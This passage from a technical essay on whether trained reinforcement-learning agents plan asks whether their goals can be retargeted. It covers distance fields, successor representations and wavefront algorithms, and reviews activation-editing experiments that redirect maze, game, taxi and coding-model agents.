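| Row 3 | 8 (start) | 7 | 8 | wall | 0 (target) |
| Row 2 | 7 | 6 | wall | wall | 1 |
| Row 1 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The value at (3,3) has risen from 2 to 8, and the square's only open neighbour, (2,3), has 7. An agent placed in the pocket therefore walks out. An agent at the start never goes in, because the squares above and below (2,3) have 6. It reaches the target in eight steps, the fewest possible, and never looks beyond the neighbouring squares.

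A set of numbers like this, giving every state's distance from the target, is a distance field. A field of true path lengths has no local minima in any maze. If the shortest route from a square takes k steps, the next square on that route is k − 1 steps from the target, so there is always a lower number to step to.

Taking a detour therefore doesn't show that the agent searches when it makes a decision. The route round the walls had to be worked out at some point, but that may have happened during training, leaving the agent with a stored distance to look up.

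A goal edit makes this harder, because path lengths, unlike straight-line distances, have no simple formula that works for every target. If the target moves to (3,3), 18 of the 20 numbers in the table change. To follow injected targets around walls, an agent needs a field for each target. It could learn values for many goals, learn which places tend to follow which, or compute a new field after each edit.

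### Values learned over many goals

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and a value function estimates how much reward the agent can expect from each state onward. If the agent loses one point for every step until it reaches its target, the value of a square under the best behaviour is minus the length of the shortest path to the target, so learning values is a way of learning distances.

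In *Navigating through Temporal Difference*, Dayan discusses an agent that has to find a goal on a grid with a barrier, without knowing where the goal is. If the agent can predict its distance from the goal before and after a step, it can use the two predictions to judge the step.

Such predictions come to reflect the walls through repeated small corrections. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s. Training moves Q(s, a) toward the immediate reward plus the value of the best action in the next state. In the cup, moving left from (3,3) gives a reward of −1 and leads to a square worth −7, so its value is −8. Early in training, the agent hasn't yet learned the −7. Accurate values appear first beside the target and spread outward with experience. Training therefore does over many runs the calculation that a planner would do before moving.

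*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) describes a value function that takes the goal as an input, called a universal value function approximator. In this setup, each goal g has its own reward function, each training run starts from a sampled state-goal pair, and the network learns Q(s, a, g). The agent takes the action with the highest value for its current goal.

An earlier system, Horde, learned a separate value function for each goal. A single network for all goals can use what it learns about one goal to help with others, and *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports strong generalisation to new goals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also reports that the greedy policy can handle pairs of actions and goals absent from training. The earlier argument against a list of trained responses doesn't rule out a network like this.

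*Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes an architecture for industrial control that would be easy to edit. One part of the network turns the state and action into a vector, another turns the goal into a vector, and a third combines them:

Q(x, u, g) = h(φₓ(x, u), φ_g(g)),

where x is the state and u the action. Replacing the goal's vector with that of another goal changes the value of every action at once. The edited agent could then walk round the cup to its new target without considering anything beyond the next step, provided the network had learned good values for that target.

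The training method also makes it harder to be sure an injected target is new to the agent. Suppose an agent sets out for (5,3) and ends up at (3,3). With hindsight learning, it can learn from the run as if (3,3) had been its goal. According to *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, this technique dramatically increases how much agents learn from each run. An agent trained this way may have practised reaching squares where nobody placed a reward.

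### The successor representation

An agent can also store a record of where it tends to go, separate from its goal. In *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, Dayan (1993) proposed representing each state by the states that tend to follow it, and showed how to learn this representation on a navigation task. It became known as the successor representation.

Its core is a table M. For states s and s′,

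M(s, s′) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · 1(sₜ = s′) | s₀ = s],

where the sum runs over t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The term 1(sₜ = s′) is 1 if the agent is in s′ at time t and 0 otherwise, and γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later visits count for less. M(s, s′) is thus the expected discounted number of visits to s′, starting from s. If R(s′) is the reward in s′, the value of s is

V(s) = Σ M(s, s′) R(s′),

summed over all s′. This follows from rearranging the usual definition of value. If T holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state, then V = R + γTR + γ²T²R + …, and taking R outside the brackets gives V = (I + γT + γ²T² + …)R = MR. The powers of T, which trace the future step by step, are now all inside M. As *Reward Bases* points out, an agent that has stored M can recompute its values immediately after any change in reward. A goal edit that moves the reward in R redirects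 the agent at once, with no lookahead.

M has a weakness, though, because it records where the agent used to go. *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts* (Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who usually drives home from work but sometimes takes the subway to a bar. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they drive home 80% of the time, home is worth 5 and the bar is worth 10. Ignoring discounting, leaving work is worth 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 = 6. If the bar's value rises to 30, the formula gives only 10, because M still contains the old 80% chance of driving home, although going straight to the bar would be worth 30.

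In a maze, this can leave an agent with no differences in value to follow. Suppose an agent in the cup layout has learned to reach (5,3) by shortest routes, preferring the top one. Starting from (2,3) or any of its neighbours, it never visits (1,1), so M's entry for (1,1) is zero at all those squares. If an experimenter makes (1,1) the only rewarding square, every neighbour of (2,3) has a value of zero.

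The problem goes away if M describes random wandering instead of the trained routes. Suppose one square is rewarding and can be reached from every other square. The value of any other square is then γ times the average value of the squares that a random step might lead to. Since γ is less than 1, at least one neighbour must have a higher value than the square itself. Moving to the neighbour with the highest value at each step therefore always leads to the target, out of the cup and around any other obstacle, though not always by the shortest route. The same M works for any target in the maze.

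Whatever policy it describes, M still depends on the old map. If someone adds or removes a wall, M has to be learned again.

### A signal spreading from the target

An agent that sees a different maze in every run can't rely on distances stored for one maze. A network could take the walls as input and learn to estimate path lengths from them, but it would have to do some calculation each time it ran. One simple calculation starts at the target and works outward.

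Roboticists call this the wavefront algorithm. *Benchmarking Highly Parallel Hardware for Spiking Neural Networks in Robotics* gives it as a single rule, in which each free cell takes a value one more than the lowest among its neighbours, and occupied cells get no value. In the cup, the target starts with 0. In the first round, (5,2) and (5,4) get 1, and in the second, the two right-hand corners get 2. The numbers spread along the top and bottom rows at the same pace and reach both (3,3) and the start in round eight. The final values are the path lengths in the table above.

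Value iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method, does the same here in a different form. It gives the target a value of 1 and repeatedly sets every other open square to γ times its best neighbour's value. A square k steps from the target ends up with γᵏ. With γ = 0.9, (3,3) gets about 0.43 and (2,3) about 0.48, so an agent that always moves to the neighbour with the highest value leaves the cup.

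Neural networks are well suited to this calculation because each round applies the same rule to every square and uses only neighbouring squares, as the layers in image-processing networks do. A network can also find the larger of two numbers, a and b, using ordinary operations. It subtracts a from b, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and adds a. A few layers could therefore carry out one round. If an experimenter overwrote the target's location before these layers, the wave would start somewhere else, and the agent would follow a new field around the walls.

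The number of layers would limit how far the wave could travel, whereas a stored distance has no such limit. If a network could run only six rounds, the wave would not reach the start of the cup, and the agent would have to rely on something else for its first steps.

Ponulak and Hopfield (2013), in *Rapid, parallel path planning by propagating wavefronts of spiking neural activity*, simulated a version inspired by the hippocampus, a brain region used in navigation. Their network has about 2,000 place cells, each responding when the simulated animal is near a particular spot. Exploration links cells whose spots are close together. To plan a route, the model briefly activates the cells at the target, and a wave of activity spreads through the network. Each cell fires once and then rests, so a later wave can't cross an area that an earlier one has just covered. As the wave passes, it strengthens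 connections that point back toward its source and weakens those that point away. The changed connections give a direction at every location, and the animal follows these directions to the target. For a new target, the model resets the connections and sends out another wave.

If there are several targets, the waves start at the same time and each location keeps the direction of whichever wave arrives first. One pass therefore selects both the nearest target and the route to it. Ponulak and Hopfield showed this in simulations but did not measure performance in detail. They noted that researchers had seen travelling waves in the hippocampus but had not linked them to spatial planning.

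Khajeh-Alijani, Urbanczik and Senn (2015), in *Scale-Free Navigational Planning by Neuronal Traveling Waves*, described a related model in which differences in timing between neighbouring neurons point toward the goal. The network's settling time gives an estimate of how long an agent waits before setting off. An agent with stored distances would have no comparable reason to wait. *A neuromorphic electronic artist for robotic painting* describes running the wavefront algorithm on a chip of artificial neurons, each representing a point on the canvas, to guide a robot's painting movements.

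A trained system may be able to apply the same local rule to much larger maps. In *The Lagrangian Brain*, He and Wu (2026) report that their network plans shortest paths in mazes with 64 times the area of its training mazes. They describe planning as a wave from the goal meeting a wave from the present. Because the rule is the same at every site, it doesn't depend on the map's size, and the network runs until nothing changes. He and Wu are reporting on their own system in a preprint, but their result suggests that good performance on an unusually large maze wouldn't rule out a spreading signal.

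### Whether the wave is a search

Ponulak and Hopfield call their method parallel search. They say wavefront methods are essentially the same as versions of A*, the standard route-finding algorithm. The wave compares alternatives when the agent needs a decision. In the cup, signals spread along the top and bottom at once, and if one route were longer, the signal from the other would reach the agent first. The 7 at (2,3) also describes a consequence, since it is the length of the best route from there. If search means comparing consequences at the moment of decision, the wave appears to count as search.

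But the network never proposes a complete route and scores it. Familiar search algorithms generate candidate solutions, and it's hard to say what the candidates would be here. The wave also labels squares the agent will never visit, and Ponulak and Hopfield note that the resulting field doesn't depend on where the agent is. They contrast their model with the conventional approach of rating possible paths one after another. Oliver Sourbut uses "search" more narrowly, only for algorithms that weigh proposals. By that definition, the wave looks more like a direct calculation of the best route.

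He and Wu write both that a circuit "searches by its own dynamics" and that their machine has "no search procedure besides its flow".

The lack of explicit routes seems a weak reason to deny that the wave is search, since good search algorithms often avoid listing them too. A planner that simulated every eight-move sequence in the cup would go through 65,536 of them, while eight rounds of the wave need at most 640 checks of neighbouring squares. The wave also uses the walls as they are now, which matters more for predicting behaviour. It can handle an unfamiliar maze in much the same way as a planner, unlike an agent with distances stored for a single map. Researchers have to look inside a trained network to find out whether it does anything like this, as they have with one that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

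### Changing the reward or changing the route

Psychologists have tested whether people rely on stored predictions by changing either the rewards in a task or the connections between its states. Momennejad, Russek and colleagues (2017), in *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*, showed people two sequences of three pictures, numbered here as 1→3→5 and 2→4→6. The sequences ended in different rewards, say 10 for picture 5 and 1 for picture 6, so picture 1 was the better place to start.

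In the next phase, participants saw only the middle and final pictures. In some games, the two final rewards swapped places. In others, the connections changed, so that picture 3 now led to picture 6 and picture 4 to picture 5. Either way, picture 2 became the better start, but participants had to work this out without seeing the starting pictures again.

The successor representation handles only the first change. Its row for picture 1 predicts a visit to picture 5, so when the reward at 5 drops to 1, the value of picture 1 drops too. When the connections change, that row still predicts picture 5 because the agent hasn't been through the new sequence from the beginning, so the agent still values picture 1 at 10. A planner that stores individual connections and combines them when deciding would handle both changes equally well. An agent that stores only the final value of each start wouldn't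 adjust to either change.

Among the 58 participants whose results counted, preferences shifted more after the rewards changed than after the connections changed. They also shifted more after the connections changed than in games where nothing changed, which the successor representation alone can't explain. Participants took longer to answer after the connections changed. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine stored predictions with some step-by-step planning.

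Another possible explanation is that people learn about rewards faster than about connections. A second experiment tested this by having participants move through the rooms of a castle, then adding a large reward to a room that the best earlier route had avoided. No connection changed, but the room had little weight in the old predictions. Participants found this about as hard as a changed connection. After an ordinary reward change, their odds of switching to the right first move were about 2.2 times those after a changed connection and about 1.9 times those after the reward was added to the avoided room.

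A larger experiment did not reproduce that last result. Musial and colleagues tested 520 people on a similar task with ten states. The 130 low-risk drinkers who did it in a setting unrelated to alcohol switched correctly after a changed connection no more often than they switched by mistake when no switch was needed. But they did as well with a reward in a place they had rarely visited as with other changes of reward. A successor representation based on their trained route can't explain this, but one based on random wandering can, and so can a planner that learns connections slowly. The data slightly favoured the random version but did not clearly separate the two. People also responded faster after changed connections, which is evidence against computationally demanding planning in that condition.

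A goal edit is like a change of reward because it moves the target without changing the map. Momennejad and colleagues point out that a planner and the successor representation make the same predictions about reward changes. An injected target far from the agent's usual routes is a harder test, and an agent that fails it may be relying on predictions from its old policy. An agent that passes could still be using stored distances for many goals, a table of random wandering or a spreading signal rather than searching.

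Changing the walls distinguishes these better. The next table shows the outcome of two changes to the cup for an agent that starts at (1,3), keeps its original target and breaks ties by moving up.

| Agent | Wall at (4,3) removed, opening the back of the cup | Wall added at (4,5), blocking the top route |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy on straight-line distance | Walks straight through in four steps | Stalls in the pocket at (3,3), as before |
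| Greedy on path lengths stored before the change | Goes round the outside in eight steps | Stalls at (3,5), next to the new wall |
| Greedy on a field recomputed from the current walls | Walks straight through in four steps | Takes the bottom route in eight steps |

The opened cup is easy for the plain greedy agent but misleads the one with stored distances, so testing both a shortcut and a blocked route is more informative than testing either alone. A planner would behave like the agent in the last row, so we can't tell from the table whether an agent that passes both tests compares routes or follows a wave. The predictions for stored distances don't apply to a network that sees the changed walls and has learned to estimate path lengths from them. Researchers can also combine a changed map with a goal edit, so that the agent needs a route to a new target through a layout it has never seen.

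## What goal edits on trained agents have shown

The maze network introduced at the start is still the most thoroughly documented case of a goal edit. Moving its target was easy, but it is much harder to tell from the results how the mouse finds its way to the new target.

### The maze network before any edit

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained the network, along with 14 others, to study agents that competently pursue the wrong goal. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers, in which each position in a grid takes its input from a small patch of the previous layer. Training lasted 200 million steps and covered 100,000 randomly generated mazes. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. The 15 networks differ in where the cheese could be during training. For the first it was always in the top-right square, for the second it could be anywhere in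 the top-right 2×2 squares, and so on up to 15×15. Mini and colleagues concentrated on the 5×5 network.

This network has no memory and computes each action from the current picture alone. It can't carry a plan from one step to the next, so it would have to do any planning afresh at every step, in a single pass through its layers.

An injected target also competes with the network's tendency to head for the top-right corner. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Trim and Grayston (2024) tested a network from the same family in a handful of mazes. With the cheese at the bottom left, the network assigned a 69% probability to moving right. When they put the mouse in the top-right corner with a clear path to the cheese, it assigned less than 10% to moving toward the cheese. These results show that the tendency can be strong, but they cover too few mazes to establish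 how common this is.

### Moving the target

The simplest edit, described earlier, sets one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a value Mini and colleagues tuned by hand on a single maze. It steers the mouse reliably when the target is in the upper right and less reliably elsewhere. Alex Turner, who supervised the project, guessed that editing about eleven activations would steer the mouse to the top-left corner of the largest mazes half the time and to the bottom-right corner 14% of the time, but he had not checked these figures.

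The team also swapped in all eleven cheese-tracking channels from other mazes and checked the network's most probable action at the decision square, where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner split. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, though not only, through the location of the cheese.

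The 40% is not a success rate, because in some mazes the old and new locations call for the same step and the action should not change, while in others the action may have changed to one that suits neither location. When Mini and colleagues took activations from mazes with cheese in the bottom right, the mouse usually went to the top-right corner instead.

The effect looks smaller when averaged over every open square in 30 mazes. Swapping in the eleven channels changed the action probabilities by an average of 0.88% when the cheese locations matched and 1.26% when they were random. Swapping in eleven other channels changed them by 0.60% and 0.54%. Mini and colleagues had expected a clearer difference, but they note that an average like this can hide large changes at a few important squares.

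They removed the cheese and targeted every open square in turn to see where they could steer the mouse. They scored each target by the geometric mean of step probabilities described earlier, which they call the normalised path probability. On 13×13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also tracks cheese in ways they did not find.

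Edits were less successful the farther the target was from the route between the start and the top-right corner. Editing seven of the channels gave an average score of about 0.9 for targets on that route, but below 0.3 for targets 25 steps away from it. Scores were also lower in larger mazes.

### What the path score hides

If the direct route has n steps and the network gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the score is

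P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose a target lies one square down a side branch. The mouse has to take nineteen steps along its usual route to the corner and then turn off. If it takes each of the nineteen with probability 0.99 but turns off with probability only 0.01, the score is

(0.99¹⁹ × 0.01)^(1/20) ≈ 0.79.

That is above the reported average for either edit, yet the mouse takes the direct route to the target less than 1% of the time. The nineteen easy steps keep the figure high even though the mouse almost always fails at the one junction that matters.

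The score can also understate how often a mouse reaches its goal. A mouse that stands still half the time and otherwise always takes the right step scores only 0.5, even though it always arrives.

The score declines with distance partly because of how it is calculated. Suppose the edit does nothing, and the target is ten steps down a branch that begins ten steps along the usual route. If the network has no memory, the mouse can turn back at any square in the branch. If the mouse takes each of the ten steps inside the branch with probability 0.05, the score is about 0.22. The score for the nearer target was 0.79, although the mouse heads for the corner in both cases.

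For this reason, Mini and colleagues also compared each score with the unedited network's score for the same square. On average, the edit raised the score at every distance from the usual route, so the decline doesn't mean the edit stops working far away. But the ratio of the two scores doesn't show how often the mouse reaches the target. In the first example, an edit that raised the probability of turning off from 0.001 to 0.01 would raise the score from 0.70 to 0.79, a ratio of 1.12, and the mouse would still miss the turn 99 times out of 100. The share of runs that reach the target and the probability of the right step at each junction would be much easier to interpret.

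### Straight-line distance or number of steps?

The main evidence for a greedy pull is how the unedited network chooses between cheese and corner. Mini and colleagues used logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. With three features, it predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether the mouse reached the cheese, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The coefficients were −1.405 for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right corner, −0.577 for the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and −0.516 for the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. The negative signs mean that the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when these distances are greater.

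The number of steps and the straight-line distance are hard to separate because their correlation is 0.886. Dropping the number of steps lowers accuracy to 81.9%, and dropping the straight-line distance lowers it to 81.7%. In a second set of 10,000 runs, the straight-line distance failed to predict the outcome in some regressions. In a regression that includes six distances, its published coefficient is positive, at +0.523. This value may be a misprint, because it is hard to reconcile with the statement that the coefficient's sign never changed across 200 random subsets of the six distances.

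Mini and colleagues repeated the three-feature regression on the networks trained with other cheese regions. They left out the first two networks, which didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right 5×5 squares.

| Training region for cheese | Steps from decision square to cheese | Straight line from decision square to cheese | Straight line from cheese to top-right corner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −0.681 | 0.000 | −1.935 |
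| 4×4 | −0.276 | −0.476 | −1.438 |
| 5×5 | −0.348 | −0.745 | −1.278 |
| 6×6 | −1.606 | −0.324 | −1.361 |
| 7×7 | −1.087 | −0.208 | −1.670 |
| 8×8 | −0.759 | −0.606 | −1.833 |
| 9×9 | −0.933 | −0.112 | −1.943 |
| 10×10 | −1.051 | −0.040 | −2.075 |
| 11×11 | −1.102 | 0.000 | −1.212 |
| 12×12 | −0.860 | 0.000 | −1.732 |
| 13×13 | −1.002 | −0.045 | −2.286 |
| 14×14 | −0.743 | 0.150 | −1.394 |
| 15×15 | −0.663 | −0.402 | −1.726 |

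The argument for a greedy pull rests on the 5×5 network, which has the largest straight-line coefficient of the thirteen. Five of the others have coefficients within 0.05 of zero, and the 14×14 network has one with the opposite sign. The clearest exceptions are the 4×4, 8×8 and 15×15 networks, with coefficients between −0.4 and −0.6.

These numbers are rough because each row comes from only about 550 mazes. For the 5×5 network, the small sample gives −0.745 for straight-line distance and −0.348 for steps, while the full set of 5,239 runs gives −0.516 and −0.577. The regression method also sets weak coefficients to exactly zero, and when two features overlap this much, it may keep one and drop the other. A zero therefore doesn't prove that straight-line distance has no influence.

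The number of steps has a negative coefficient in every row, but a greedy mouse that uses only straight-line distance could produce the same pattern. At a given straight-line distance, a route with more steps winds more and gives the mouse more places to get stuck. It would reach the cheese less often even without any information about the number of steps, and the regression records only whether it got there.

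In one pair of mazes, Mini and colleagues lengthened the route to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances from the decision square to the cheese and to the corner the same. The network's action probabilities then shifted sharply away from the cheese. This more direct evidence suggests that the layout of the walls affects the choice itself, though it comes from only one pair.

The network's success on its training task is better evidence against the plain greedy rule. In a sample of 10,000 random mazes, it found the cheese essentially every time when the cheese was in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right. Routes from the bottom left to the top right of these mazes must often double back, which a plain greedy mouse can't do.

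The network can get around walls on the way to the top right, but it may not be able to do so for every target. It could have learned to estimate distances to the top-right region from a picture of the maze, and have only a short-range attraction to cheese elsewhere. That would explain why injected targets work best in the upper right and close to the usual route. A general search whose output competes with a habit of going to the corner would also explain it. Distinguishing these explanations requires separating injected targets by whether the route to them doubles back, but the published averages combine both kinds.

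### Switching between familiar targets

A follow-up project at the University of Cape Town studied an agent with several targets. It used Heist, a game from the same collection as the mazes. The agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open matching locks, and finishes by reaching a gem. The network was smaller, with five convolutional layers.

This network used the same channels for all four objects, but they responded to each object at a different strength. That suggested a very crude edit, adding the same number to every activation in a layer. The test maze was a cross with no locks and one object in each arm. Without an edit, the agent went for the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 in one layer sent it to the green key 94% of the time, while subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52% of the time. In an earlier layer, adding just 0.3 sent the agent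 to the red key 75% of the time.

Strongly negative activations seem to mark places the agent has yet to visit, and they rise toward zero as it collects objects. Adding a constant may therefore imitate a later stage of the game, when a different key is next. In line with this, setting the activations to zero in three of the four arms sent the agent into the remaining arm every time. It avoided the zeroed arms even when the objects had changed places.

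The Heist edits change which object the agent goes for and leave its ability to navigate largely intact. But a cross-shaped maze requires little of that ability, because an agent can reach an object without looking ahead if it picks an arm and keeps approaching the object there. All four objects were also targets in training, so the results don't show that the agent could pursue a new one. The edit also gives less control than the one on the maze network, because it is hard to predict which object a given number will make the agent pursue.

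In the blog post *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush tried to retarget an agent's long-term reasoning in a more complicated game, Craftax. He expected the game, a two-dimensional relative of Minecraft in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights monsters, to encourage such reasoning. His agent was a transformer, the type of network used in language models, with about 5 million parameters and a record of its past observations. He trained it for a billion steps.

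Bush first trained linear probes to read the agent's current goal from its activations. These probes were accurate, but probes trained on the raw observation were too, because what the agent can see and what it is carrying often make the best next action obvious. Editing the activations with the activation probes' directions did not make the agent pursue other goals.

He then trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps on altered rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, while penalising large changes to the weights. For each reward, he took the weights that had changed most and transplanted their new values into the original agent. Transplanting 500 to 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to do as well on the new reward as the retrained copy. Similar transplants produced agents that crafted torches or built bridges across water.

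Bush concluded that the agent has, at least in part, "retargetable goal-conditioned reflexes", but no long-term reasoning that accepts new goals. He thinks the transplanted weights probably strengthen immediate responses to particular situations. The agent also seems to have separate weights for particular goals rather than a shared mechanism that could take any goal.

The positive half of that conclusion has better support than the negative half. Probes can't show that the agent lacks a representation of its goal when the same information is already available in its input, and an activation edit that has no effect may have been the wrong edit. Bush himself calls the results inconclusive on whether the agent has goal information that could be used to control it. The transplants also don't isolate the goal. Fifty million steps of practice on cows can teach an agent how to hunt them as well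 as train it to pursue them, so the transplanted weights may contain both the skill and the goal.

### Redirecting agents whose mechanism is better understood

A successful redirect would be weaker evidence of search if researchers could produce one in an agent known to work differently. Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, come close to doing this. Their agent learns to reach a goal without any reward from its environment. It represents states, and pairs of a state s and an action a, as vectors, and scores an action by the product

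φ(s, a) · ψ(g),

where ψ(g) is the goal's vector. Training brings φ(s, a) into line with the average vector of the states that tend to follow. The score therefore summarises where an action usually leads, much as the successor representation does, and the agent has no need to simulate a route when it moves.

Bastankhah and colleagues gave the states in one patch of floor in a four-room maze the same vector as the goal. The agent was strongly drawn to the patch, and even when it reached the real goal, it often detoured to the patch first. In another experiment, they gave every state in one room the negative of the goal's vector. The agent then avoided that room and found other routes to the goal, both during training and afterwards. This test is easier than one with no retraining, because an agent that keeps training with an edit in place can learn values that suit the edit. Even so, the result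 shows that sensible new routes around walls can come from learned values alone.

In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) found something closer to the plain greedy rule in a network trained on random taxi rides through Manhattan. The network receives the origin, the destination and the turns so far, and predicts the next turn. Its activations encode the direction from the taxi to its destination, in what Beckmann and colleagues call a goal compass. When they fixed the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi followed it for 12 moves with a median error of 18.1 degrees. When they erased the compass, the taxi still made legal moves but had great difficulty reaching distant destinations.

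By their account, the model selects its next move by combining two signals, one favouring moves that are legal at the current intersection and the other favouring moves toward the destination. This is almost the small network sketched earlier for following the greedy rule, with street directions in place of walls. The model also encodes which intersection each street leads to, which a planner would need, but this explanation of its choices doesn't require it to look further along the route. Heading roughly toward the destination usually works in a street grid with few dead ends.

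Beckmann and colleagues also tested two networks trained on other kinds of ride, one on shortest paths and the other on shortest paths with some noise. Both developed a compass that the researchers could use for steering, with errors of 25.8 and 23.2 degrees respectively, but had poor internal maps. The researchers could read the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy at only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections, compared with 99.6% for the network trained on random rides.

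Beckmann and colleagues also tested how well the taxis recovered from interference. At each move, with 75% probability, they forced the taxi to make the legal move its network rated least likely. They stopped interfering once the taxi had just enough moves left to reach its destination. The network trained on random rides still arrived 63.1% of the time, but the other two arrived 0.0% and 0.2% of the time. Redirecting the compass alone would have produced a response in all three networks, and would not have revealed that two of them couldn't find their way once they left their usual routes.

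### Goal edits in language models

Edits to language models have sometimes failed and sometimes worked. In the text-based grids described earlier, Arghal and colleagues moved either the agent or the goal in a copy of the grid and transferred activations from one version to the other. They used only cases where the two versions called for different actions and the model chose correctly in both. In 456 runs with edits to a single layer, the model's chosen action never changed. The model could handle the new position when it appeared in the text, so the edits probably failed because changing one layer was not enough.

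Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with a 32-billion-parameter coding model, Qwen-2.5-Coder. They gave it a numbered set of small tasks, such as checking a list of words for palindromes, and looked for activations that encode the next task. They found them in 122 attention heads, the components that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Transplanting the heads' outputs from a Python program into a C++ program made the model start the same task in C++ about 87% of the time on average, and up to 96%. This worked even when the outputs came from the indentation at the start of the line, before the model had written any code for the task. Another language model judged the results and gave credit for partial matches, so these rates are somewhat inflated.

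The transplant can't just copy the next few tokens, because the code differs between the two languages. The model takes a description of what to do and works out how to do it in the new setting. This is more impressive retargeting than sending a mouse down a different corridor, but it doesn't require the model to compare courses of action, because the prompt lists the tasks in order and each is independent of the others.

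Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model repeatedly rereads the task description, compares it with the code so far and continues with whatever remains, rather than carrying a goal forward from token to token. In support of this, they found that changing what the heads read from the description partway through a task made the model switch to a different task. A process like this can stay on task for a long time without planning ahead, much as the maze network can keep approaching a target that it has to locate again at every step. Sen Sharma and colleagues also found that models of this size don't reliably keep to a goal when they meet an unexpected obstacle.

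## Detours: must the agent first move away from the target?

Most of the agents described so far could have reached their new targets just by stepping toward them. An experimenter can rule this out by putting the injected target where every direct route first leads away from it.

### Setting up the test

In the cup layout, suppose the agent stands at (2,3), at the mouth of the cup, and an edit puts the target at (5,3), behind the cup's back wall. A plain greedy agent goes right and stalls in the pocket, as before. An agent that accounts for the walls goes up or down, and either step increases the straight-line distance to the target from 3 to about 3.16.

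The experimenter should record this first move, because an agent can also reach the target by wandering at random. A walker that picks a random open neighbouring square at each step takes about 104 steps on average to get from (2,3) to the target, compared with seven by the shortest route. It would therefore usually arrive in a run of several hundred steps. If the network outputs probabilities, the experimenter can read the probability of each first move without running the agent.

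A greedy agent that sometimes moves at random is even harder to distinguish from a planner by watching it reach its target. *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It* (Madani, Burns and colleagues, 2026) compares mostly hand-written strategies for finding food on 15×15 grids. Barriers filled 30% of the squares, and about a tenth of them changed places each day. A purely greedy agent got stuck in dead ends, so one strategy alternated greedy movement with bouts of random movement. This mixture took 200 steps on average, compared with 80 for an agent that built a map from memory and planned its route with A*. The medians were much closer, at 37 for the mixture and 35 for the planner, because the planner's advantage came from the days when food took unusually long to find. It would be hard to tell from a few ordinary runs which agent was planning.

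The test also needs a control run with a real target at (5,3) in the same layout, to show whether the unedited agent can make this detour. If the agent first moves up for the real target but right for the injected one, the edit is probably at fault. If it first moves right for both, it can't make the detour, and its failure on the injected target is no evidence against the edit.

A random walker's first move from (2,3) is correct half the time, because two of the four neighboring squares are on a shortest route. Blocking one of the two routes lowers this chance level to a quarter. Testing several layouts helps more, because a network that always responds the same way to the same picture gives only one independent result per picture.

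The experimenter also needs a matched layout without the wall. With (4,3) open, the target is three steps straight ahead, and an agent that was responding to the wall should now go right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the edited agent goes up 70% of the time with the wall and 65% without it. The wall then accounts for only five of those 70 percentage points. The rest could be a habit of going up, much like the maze network's habit of heading for the top-right corner.

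### Following the wall

An agent can get around an obstacle of unknown shape by following its edge. In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles*, Lumelsky and Stepanov (1987) designed strategies of this kind for a robot that has only its own coordinates and the target's, and detects obstacles only by touch. The robot can move straight toward the target, follow an obstacle's edge or stop, and its memory holds only a few numbers.

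Their first strategy, Bug1, works as follows:

1. Move straight toward the target until you reach it or hit an obstacle.
2. Follow the obstacle's edge all the way round, noting the point nearest the target.
3. Take the shorter way along the edge back to that point, then return to step 1.

If the straight line from the nearest point leads into the same obstacle, the target is unreachable and the robot stops. Otherwise Bug1 always arrives, and its path is never longer than

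D + 1.5 × (p₁ + p₂ + …),

where D is the straight-line distance from start to target, and the p's are the perimeters of all the obstacles that come within D of the target. The robot always leaves an obstacle at a point nearer the target than where it hit it, so the straight stretches add up to at most D. Each obstacle costs one full circuit, plus at most half a circuit to get back to the leaving point.

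Bug2 avoids the full circuits. The robot walks along an imaginary line from start to target. When it hits an obstacle, it turns left and follows the edge until it meets the line again, at a point nearer the target than where it hit, with the way ahead clear. The path is at most

D + ½ × (n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + …),

where each n is the number of times the line crosses that obstacle. For simple shapes this is better than Bug1's guarantee. The cup has a perimeter of 12 if each square is one unit wide, so from (2,3) the limit is 15 for Bug2 and 21 for Bug1. An obstacle that winds back and forth across the line can make Bug2 retrace the same stretch several times.

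On the grid, a Bug2 agent starting at (2,3) steps into the pocket, hits the back wall, turns left and comes back out. At (2,3) it is back on the line, but it is farther from the target than when it hit the wall, so it keeps following the edge over the top. It arrives in nine steps, two more than necessary. Changing the target's coordinates is enough to redirect it, so it would pass any goal-injection test that checked only for arrival. Lumelsky and Stepanov similarly conclude that, in mazes with solid walls, an agent that knows where the target is can find a route by touch, without a full map.

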